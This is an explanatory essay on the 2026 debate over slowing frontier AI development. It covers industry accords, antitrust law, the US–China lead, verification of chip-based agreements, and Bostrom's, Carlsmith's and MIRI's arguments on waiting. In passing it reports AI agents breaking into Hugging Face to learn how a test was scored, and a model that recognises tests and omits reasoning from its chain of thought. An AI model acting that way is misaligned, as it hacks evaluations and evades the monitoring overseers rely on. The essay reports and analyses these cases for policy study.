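The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is similarly limited because it has no penalties and doesn't mention speed. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Each agreed to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results.

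Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much by speeding up as it did before. If the accord led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, that would be a remarkable success. But in the model, companies would respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

### Competition law

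If a common rule works much better than one company holding back alone, AI companies could try to agree on one. But competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products, because customers usually pay more for less as a result. An agreement to delay the next generation of models could look much like an agreement of that kind, whatever the motive.

Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. He said governments needn't join the discussions, only permit them. Constantin points out that a US waiver would not solve the problem in Europe. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and the only standards agreed between competitors that it informally protects are those on sustainability.

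American antitrust law allows some cooperation between companies. According to Gan, the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and work on standards under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Companies may therefore face little legal trouble if they agree on how to test a model. A shared limit on how fast they improve their models is riskier, because it restricts what they can sell. Citing the law firm Crowell & Moring, Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise concerns.

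*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". There is some reason for suspicion, because the companies that would negotiate the limit would also gain from keeping newcomers out. A narrow exemption could reduce this danger by covering safety and the speed of research but not prices, customers or staff pay, and by having officials attend the talks. Congress could also set the limit itself, so that companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal with each other.

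### The American lead over China

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project put the American lead at about four to eight months in August 2026, but it thought China would need a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies get much of their progress from American work and would have less to copy. They use algorithms that Americans discovered, and they train their models on the outputs of American models, which is known as distillation.

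Gan works out how large this effect would have to be. If *u* is the ratio of the progress a follower gets from copying to the progress it makes through its own research, then at a steady research speed

time to catch up ÷ current lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

During an American pause, a six-month lead over China would last twelve months only if about 80% of China's progress came from American work. Nobody has measured that share. If it is much lower, a pause could be safe for little more than six months.

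The lead in computing power is larger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the United States had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, though it calls the lead fragile, partly because of limits on the electricity grid. Amodei wrote in January that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

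Racing could also help China. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so China might steal a very capable model soon after one of them builds it. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing capabilities while improving security as fast as possible could even leave the United States further ahead once AI surpasses people.

However, if China keeps racing, the way the United States slows down matters. In Gan's model, the chance that either country causes a catastrophe is 80% if both race. A 12-month American pause at the start, used for safety research, lowers it to 29%. Requiring minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers lowers it to 41%. But a ceiling on monthly risk raises it to 97%, and making researchers use older models raises it to 87%. Those last two rules reduce the danger from American companies, but they slow these companies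 most near the end, when China's models have become dangerous and China has time to catch up.

These figures assume that the danger ends in both countries as soon as either one finishes, for instance because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. If both countries pause for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7% if this assumption is true and 79% if it is false.

It is also unclear what a lead in AI would achieve. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances also matter. According to RAND, economists disagree about whether an early lead would last or rivals would soon catch up by investing and imitating. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the case for racing assumes both that the winner would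 gain a decisive advantage and that somebody else is racing too.

### China's position and export controls

Chinese leaders have called for international cooperation on AI without offering to slow down. Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Among Chinese companies, Zhipu AI signed the voluntary safety commitments that developers made in Seoul in May 2024, while DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that year that his company was aiming for AGI. He said its main problem was access to advanced chips, not money.

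These statements are old by the standards of AI, and none of them shows what China would do if the United States slowed down first. The AI Futures Project thinks China might slow down too, because it also wants AI to be safe. If China didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead, provided it noticed in time.

Export controls on chips are meant to prolong the lead. Sehgal and Harrison (2025) write in *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI* that Presidents Trump and Xi left the controls unchanged when they agreed a one-year trade truce in October 2025. Within days, Trump signalled that he would allow limited sales by Nvidia, then reversed course. According to Parekh, Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have disagreed over China all year.

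In Gan's model, controls don't delay China much. Halving the growth of China's research capacity, a rough stand-in for restricting its chips, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate at which China absorbs American advances lengthens it to 14.9. These cuts aren't equally difficult, so the comparison doesn't prove that security is more worthwhile than export controls, but it suggests that neither would extend a one-year lead to several years.

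Controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to hold back Chinese AI risk conflict and could undo progress towards a global safety framework. Someone who thinks a year is enough to make AI safe may accept those risks, but they are much harder to accept for someone who expects alignment to take a decade, because only an agreement could provide that much time.

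### Checking an agreement through chips and data centres

Neither country would trust the other's word. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control is ill suited to AGI. One obvious difficulty is that a model is a file, which is far easier to copy and hide than a missile.

Chips are relatively easy to track because training a frontier model takes a great many of them and they come from a very specific supply chain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes this supply chain as a significant source of leverage. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*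 (2025) provides draft treaty text and a plan for introducing it in stages.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* shows how checking an AI agreement might work. In the scenario, the United States and China make an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Gan explains that during the pause, each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres. Training may take place only in audited clusters, and research is open to view.

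Inspectors would have to check the declarations against other records, such as chip makers' sales. They would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. The AI Futures Project suggests using network taps to monitor the data moving between machines, and modifying data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. Running and training are becoming harder to tell apart, because in reinforcement learning a model spends a lot of its time producing output, much as it does for customers.

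Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. The group calls them "dark compute" and wants governments to start limiting them now, before there are many. Inspectors also can't measure improvements in training methods. If researchers find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the chips, a hidden cluster that was once too small to matter could become a serious threat. And inspections can weaken a country's security by revealing its secrets, a risk that Gan's model leaves out.

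### How long an agreement could hold

Even with good inspections, an agreement may become harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Both countries' stocks of chips keep growing during a pause, so each month either country would have less time to respond if the other secretly resumed development. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out when inspections would stop being worth their cost.

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every case. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if the agreement holds, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and restarts the race. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is *p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2, so cheating has no advantage once *p* reaches about 32%. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors need to work faster to reach that 32%, and faster inspection costs more.

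| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up | Average time in which inspectors must find a secret programme | Value of the agreement after inspection costs (racing = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

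After about 19 months, inspections cost more than the agreement is worth, and both countries would rather race. The agreement lasts until about month 32 if inspections cost half as much, and never starts if they cost twice as much. If restarting development after catching a cheat takes two months, the agreement ends in month 11. If both countries are required to do the same amount of safety research, it lasts until about month 25, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable.

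An agreement is harder for closely matched rivals. If the follower has as many chips as the leader but is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and at the assumed cost of inspection the agreement can't start. So the United States would probably find an agreement easier to maintain while it still has a clear lead, although China would also have the most reason then to resent being held in second place.

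The 19-month figure rests on payoffs and inspection costs that Gan chose for illustration, so it is not a forecast. A 32% chance of being caught deters only a government that weighs the risks and rewards as the model does. Gan also assumes that racing is much less dangerous than it is in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Under that scenario's risks, restarting the race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let cheating go unpunished. The threat to restart it becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only from month 6 to month 10.

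Plan A's pause lasts five years, much longer than any of these examples. It begins with more capable AI models than Gan's, so the dates don't carry over directly, but growing computing power should have a similar effect. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing, so the countries could slow the shrinking by also agreeing to limit how many new chips they install. Such a limit would be expensive for chip makers and for everyone who wants to use AI, and inspectors would have to watch the factories as well as the data centres.

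## Arguments for and against making capabilities wait for safety

Even a good agreement would hold capabilities back for only a limited time, and it would require large sacrifices. Some people think these are justified because capabilities have to wait for safety techniques. Others think waiting would be harmful or unnecessary, and still others think a year or two would be far too short.

### Failures that nobody can learn from

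People have usually made dangerous technology safer by studying accidents. Engineers investigate a plane crash and fix the fault in later planes. This works only if people survive each failure and can still act on what they learned. Loss of control is by definition extremely hard or impossible to reverse. So if an AI system could cause it, the safeguards have to work before that system runs, because people may not get a chance to improve them afterwards.

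Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who quit a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, disputes the idea that one failure would be final. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that no single new model will be far enough ahead to take over, since new models need enormous investment, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far been gradual advances on earlier ones. The Hugging Face break-in fits his view quite well, since the company shut the agents out within days and OpenAI then changed how it trains and monitors its models.

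However, the harm was small mainly because the agents' abilities were limited. Smooth progress will probably give people useful warnings, but the argument for waiting holds if there is even one later failure that they can't recover from. People also can't learn from a failure they don't notice. OpenAI took 11 days to discover agents that were making little effort to hide. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe scenarios, people may be unable to detect an incident or trace its cause.

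### Safety research takes time even when AI does it

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but gives only his own views, makes a simpler argument for waiting. At each stage, developers need enough time to make sure the next AI systems won't destroy humanity. AI can do much of that work, but it still takes time. In some realistic scenarios, there won't be enough time unless people hold capabilities back, so they should be able to do that. He writes that opponents who accept these scenarios as realistic are in effect saying "our plan is to die" if one of them occurs.

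One objection is that AI will make safety research so fast that the wait hardly matters. Carlsmith also wants to automate alignment research, because he thinks human researchers are too few and too slow. But AI speeds up capability research too, so faster safety work doesn't by itself put safety ahead. A more practical objection is that serious restraint will never happen, and that people should spend their effort elsewhere. Carlsmith thinks this underestimates how much political will can change once AI starts to transform people's lives. The events of 2026 partly support him, since several company leaders now favour a slowdown they would have opposed a few years ago.

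The argument mostly supports having the ability to slow down, which the employees' July letter also requested. Deciding to slow down also requires judging how large the danger is and how quickly research is reducing it. Carlsmith criticises people who would stop AI over a 1% risk without considering how quickly research is reducing that risk, or who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety. He prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability and give developers a realistic way to get permission to continue.

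### Whether there is always one more model to study

Extra time helps only if researchers have something useful to do with it. Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to show the problems that matter. He now supports a slowdown because current models show them. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a general form of this argument. If safety work is most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, the best plan might be to get as close to that point as possible and then stop.

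In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) expects a "safety windfall" when AGI first exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. Safety would improve very quickly for weeks or months and fairly quickly for about another year. Progress would then slow because researchers would have solved the easier problems. He therefore favours moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

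But this reasoning can justify every step, because the next model will always resemble the dangerous one more closely than the current model does, and so be more informative to study. A developer who accepted this each time would eventually build the dangerous model to learn how to make it safe. To stop just short of it, the developer would have to know where the danger begins. Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, when the driver needs to stop. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

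Amodei's own version is less open to this objection because it suggests when to stop. If current models really are the "gold mine" of insight he describes, researchers already have more to study than they have time for, even without a new model. But this favours pausing development for a while, not just slowing it. His case for continuing therefore has to rest mostly on his other reasons, including competition with authoritarian states.

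Researchers can also study some dangers without building a stronger model, by deliberately training a model to have a particular flaw. Such models are called "model organisms", after the species that biologists study, such as fruit flies. An artificial flaw may differ from one that arises by itself, so this method can't entirely replace studying advanced models, but it weakens the claim that safety research must wait for them.

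### Stronger AI for defence

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defence. Some people will instruct agents to do harm, and those agents may go further than their operators intended. To protect against them, people will need powerful, aligned AI that can secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act, and invent new kinds of protection.

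Pachocki limits this argument, writing that people must not let the need for defence become "an excuse for recklessness". The limit follows from his premise that the defender must be aligned, because a model with access to the computer systems of every bank and power station would be a terrible threat if it had the wrong goals. So the need for defence can't justify building models faster than developers can align them, unless the attackers are so dangerous that an unreliable defender is better than none.

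Many of the most urgent defensive jobs also don't need smarter models. Pachocki says people have a narrow window to use the best available models to make critical systems more secure. A hospital with old software needs someone to find the flaws, repair them and check that the equipment still works. A slowdown would give it more time. The argument against slowing down is stronger when only one company does it, since attackers could then get better models elsewhere.

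### The cost of delay in lives

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that people could trust might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will die without the operation.

He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately. Compared with never launching it, launching now gives people a longer life on average if

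(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

People could also wait while safety research lowers the risk, though some would die in the meantime. The table shows the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when all years of life count equally.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
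|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly fall is relative, so a fall of 10% takes a risk of 50% down to 45%. Long waits make sense when research works well enough to be worth waiting for but too slowly to finish soon. In the model, people should stop waiting once the risk has fallen to

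(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r measures how fast the risk falls. If the risk falls 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and by the formula the best choice for people alive today is to accept a 19% chance that everyone dies.

Häggström calls the acceleration he sees in this paper abhorrent, but its numbers also support a long wait. If the risk is 20% and research halves it every year, the best wait is 2.6 years, longer than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

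The result also depends heavily on Bostrom's choice to consider only people who exist now and leave future generations for later work. Carlsmith regards this as a serious moral omission. If the aim is for civilisation to survive, the risk of delaying by a year is that something else destroys it first. Carlsmith uses 0.1% a year for this risk. If a 50% risk from AI fell by a tenth each year, the yearly drop would exceed 0.1 percentage points for about 37 years.

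Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% is too high. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.8% of the population each year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of about 20 years with Carlsmith's rate of 0.75%, compared with 9.4 years with Bostrom's. The right answer for people alive now is probably somewhere between the two, because their death rate will rise as they age.

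The answer also depends on how much people care about the distant future. If they care as much about their thousandth year as about next year, launching immediately beats never launching at any risk up to 97%. That limit falls to about 44% if each year counts 3% less than the one before.

Bostrom stresses that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, since nobody can choose a date for superintelligence. A real pause could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again. It could also move the work into secret military projects or become a permanent ban. These risks are good reasons to design a slowdown carefully and set clear conditions for ending it.

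### Concentrated power and who sets the pace

Holding back AI worldwide would require an authority that could inspect AI projects and stop them. Such an authority would be very powerful and might be impossible to remove. Belrose (2023) concludes in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that even a successful global pause would do more harm than good on average, because enforcing it would make permanent global tyranny too likely.

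This objection is much weaker against national regulation. Carlsmith points out that the American aviation regulator certifies planes without building any, and that many companies can still compete to make them. An AI regulator could work the same way. Nobody is clearly neutral between rival countries. The United States would worry that if it gave an international body the evidence that its next model was safe, Chinese inspectors might take the technical secrets home. Countries might then share everything in one giant project, or one of them might impose its rules on the rest by force.

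The danger grows with the length of the pause because training methods keep improving. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developers stopped advancing, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years (8 × log₂10 ≈ 27 months). One with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. To prevent this, inspectors would eventually have to watch researchers and their ideas as well as data centres, a frightening amount of surveillance. But Carlsmith thinks limits on computing power alone could work for at least a few years. Fear of tyranny is therefore a strong reason to avoid a ban lasting decades, but a fairly weak reason to avoid a shorter pause.

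Leaving AI unrestricted could also concentrate power in whichever company or government wins the race. Companies now decide how fast to develop AI. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but says Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei could revise them if they got in the way. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can replace the state. The evaluators lack a bank supervisor's legal backing, and those who earn far less than the engineers beside them will probably want jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, an energy company that later collapsed.

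This is a good objection to voluntary pacing, and the agency Amodei proposed in November doesn't exist yet. Pachocki also wants mandatory safety standards, and would let outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforce them. Carlsmith argues that a company taking a meaningful risk of killing everyone should need approval from a neutral body, based on evidence at least as detailed as regulators require for nuclear power. An agency could be incompetent or do what the industry wants, but it wouldn't lose customers by saying no, as Anthropic would.

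### The case for prohibition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that a modest slowdown misses the point. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes five claims:

1. AI progress won't stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence will very probably pursue goals.
3. Those goals will very probably be the wrong ones.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
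5. A sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent catastrophe.

It concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

In support of the first claim, MIRI notes that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, took three days to get from no knowledge of the game to playing better than any human. It adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A single game is weak evidence about intelligence in general, but the claim has become hard to deny. Pachocki, who is well placed to know, writes that machines are starting to exceed human intelligence in transformative ways.

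The third claim is much more controversial. Amodei thinks that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from text, which gives developers a better starting point than a random goal. MIRI could answer that decent behaviour in today's models is weak evidence of how a far more capable model would behave. That is fair, but it also means that current models can't provide strong evidence that a superintelligence's goals will very probably be wrong, so the case for prohibition relies mostly on theory.

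In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They hope that people with enhanced intelligence could eventually work out how to build superintelligence safely. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, and a ban lasting that long would have to hold despite many years of improvements in algorithms. He supports restraint but thinks it would be a mistake to abandon alignment research and rely entirely on a ban, because the research could help whether or not the ban succeeded.

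Lifland takes a position between MIRI's and Amodei's. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China still insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. His group, the AI Futures Project, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

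Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most people who signed the July letter want only to avoid an extreme acceleration. Evidence that a full stop would be harmful is therefore not necessarily evidence against their position.

### Doubts about the danger

All these arguments depend on loss of control being a serious possibility. LeCun thinks it isn't. He has argued for years that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. But the usual argument that AI could escape human control doesn't depend on such a desire. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have done so to get information about how a test was scored.

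Kapoor and Narayanan see AI as a "normal technology", similar in some ways to electricity. They expect its effects to spread over decades, because organisations and habits change slowly. They also think people can keep control through ordinary means such as restricted permissions and audits, even if alignment is imperfect. If they are right, societies can adapt as problems appear, and holding back capabilities would do a lot of harm and little good.

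The Hugging Face break-in supports their view about ordinary safeguards, since better isolation and monitoring might well have stopped it. It gives less support to the idea that slow adoption gives people time. The agents caused harm during a test, before any customer had adopted the model, and a system that can break into other companies can harm them even if they haven't installed it.

People who are sceptical about superintelligence can still object to how companies develop AI. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport supports continued AI progress but objects to the "eccentric way" in which a small group of companies pursues it.

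The formal evidence for loss of control is weaker than many people who fear it would like. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about which abilities would be enough to cause it. In their October review, Uuk and colleagues examined eight properties that could contribute to loss of control and found none "highly plausible". They rated strategic deception "weakly plausible", autonomous replication "speculative", and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) "weakly implausible".

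These low ratings are more convincing for two reasons. Uuk and Koivula both work for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause, so they had no obvious motive to play down the danger. They also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably gave them too many striking positive results.

But the review covers systems only up to mid-2025. GPT-6 Astra has since often shown signs of recognising tests, so the review's rating for situational awareness looks out of date. The July break-in also provides some of the evidence from outside the laboratory that the older studies lacked, though it doesn't show that agents would try to seize power or stop people from switching them off. After 2026, it is hard to maintain that serious misbehaviour happens only in artificial experiments, but it is still reasonable to doubt that such misbehaviour will lead to permanent loss of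 control.

### How hard alignment is

This dispute depends largely on how difficult alignment will turn out to be. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (late 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic uses a scale by the researcher Chris Olah that compares alignment to other achievements. The table gives one interpretation of the levels, and the conclusions about waiting in its last column are not Hubinger's.

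| Difficulty | What alignment would require | What follows for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Removing bad behaviour that is easy to see | Little reason to wait |
| Steam engine | Ordinary engineering, with repeated faults and repairs | Short waits to fix each fault |
| Apollo programme | A huge, deliberate effort on problems that have mostly not appeared yet | A slowdown of years could make a large difference |
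| P versus NP (a problem in computer science that resisted experts for decades) | A breakthrough that nobody can schedule | A year or two would achieve little, so prohibition looks more attractive |

Hubinger thought that most current models were "pretty well aligned". He expected developers to succeed if they only had to remove behaviour they could easily detect. He remained worried because developers had not yet faced the hardest problems, and alignment could still turn out to be at the Apollo level of difficulty.

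Those problems include overseeing systems smarter than their overseers and ensuring that a model behaves well where nobody can check. In early 2024 Hubinger gave a 20% to 25% chance of catastrophe from training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. Such tasks reward an agent for gathering resources and influence, and an agent with the wrong goals could learn to look aligned to keep those goals. In 2025 he still considered this the most worrying route, but thought developers had barely begun that kind of training. He had lowered his estimate for another route, in which pre-training alone produces a misaligned model, from between 5% and 10% to between 1% and 5%.

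There is a respectable case that alignment is going well. Researchers once worried about how to give AI any understanding of human values, but pre-training on human text turned out to provide much of it. Developers have also improved their methods from one model to the next. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. Ryan Greenblatt said that basic methods for using AI to supervise other AI had worked better than he expected.

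Several people who welcome this progress don't think it settles the matter. Jan Leike said researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expects many methods to start failing once models are far more capable than people. He has written that political will for international coordination and heavy spending on safety could bring the risk down to 7%. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors. So even if the safety problem can be solved, there is a reason to make capabilities wait if competition would otherwise keep companies from solving it.

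Evidence since Hubinger's essay points somewhat more towards the harder levels. He argued that developers could still catch misaligned models for three reasons: the models wrote their bad reasoning in the chain of thought, they were poor at hiding it, and staged tests could draw it out. The first two were fairly true of the July agents. But GPT-6 Astra can leave much more out of its reasoning, and it often recognises tests. Even so, Astra behaved better than its predecessor in most of OpenAI's tests, so ordinary engineering hasn't stopped working. Mowshowitz calls Amodei's outlook the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", in which AI turns out well if everyone does their job. That theory would be sensible at the steam-engine level, but at the Apollo level, doing the job properly would probably take more time than the current race allows.

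Bostrom's table shows how much the difficulty of making AI safe affects the case for waiting. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people who care only about those now alive should wait 9.4 years when it starts at 50%, and not at all when it starts at 5%. The difference between those starting risks is close to the change in Dalrymple's estimate, so a change like his would reverse the advice even if values stayed the same. For people who also care about future generations, Carlsmith's figure for other dangers to civilisation would justify waiting about 15 more years to reduce a 5% risk that falls by 10% a year.
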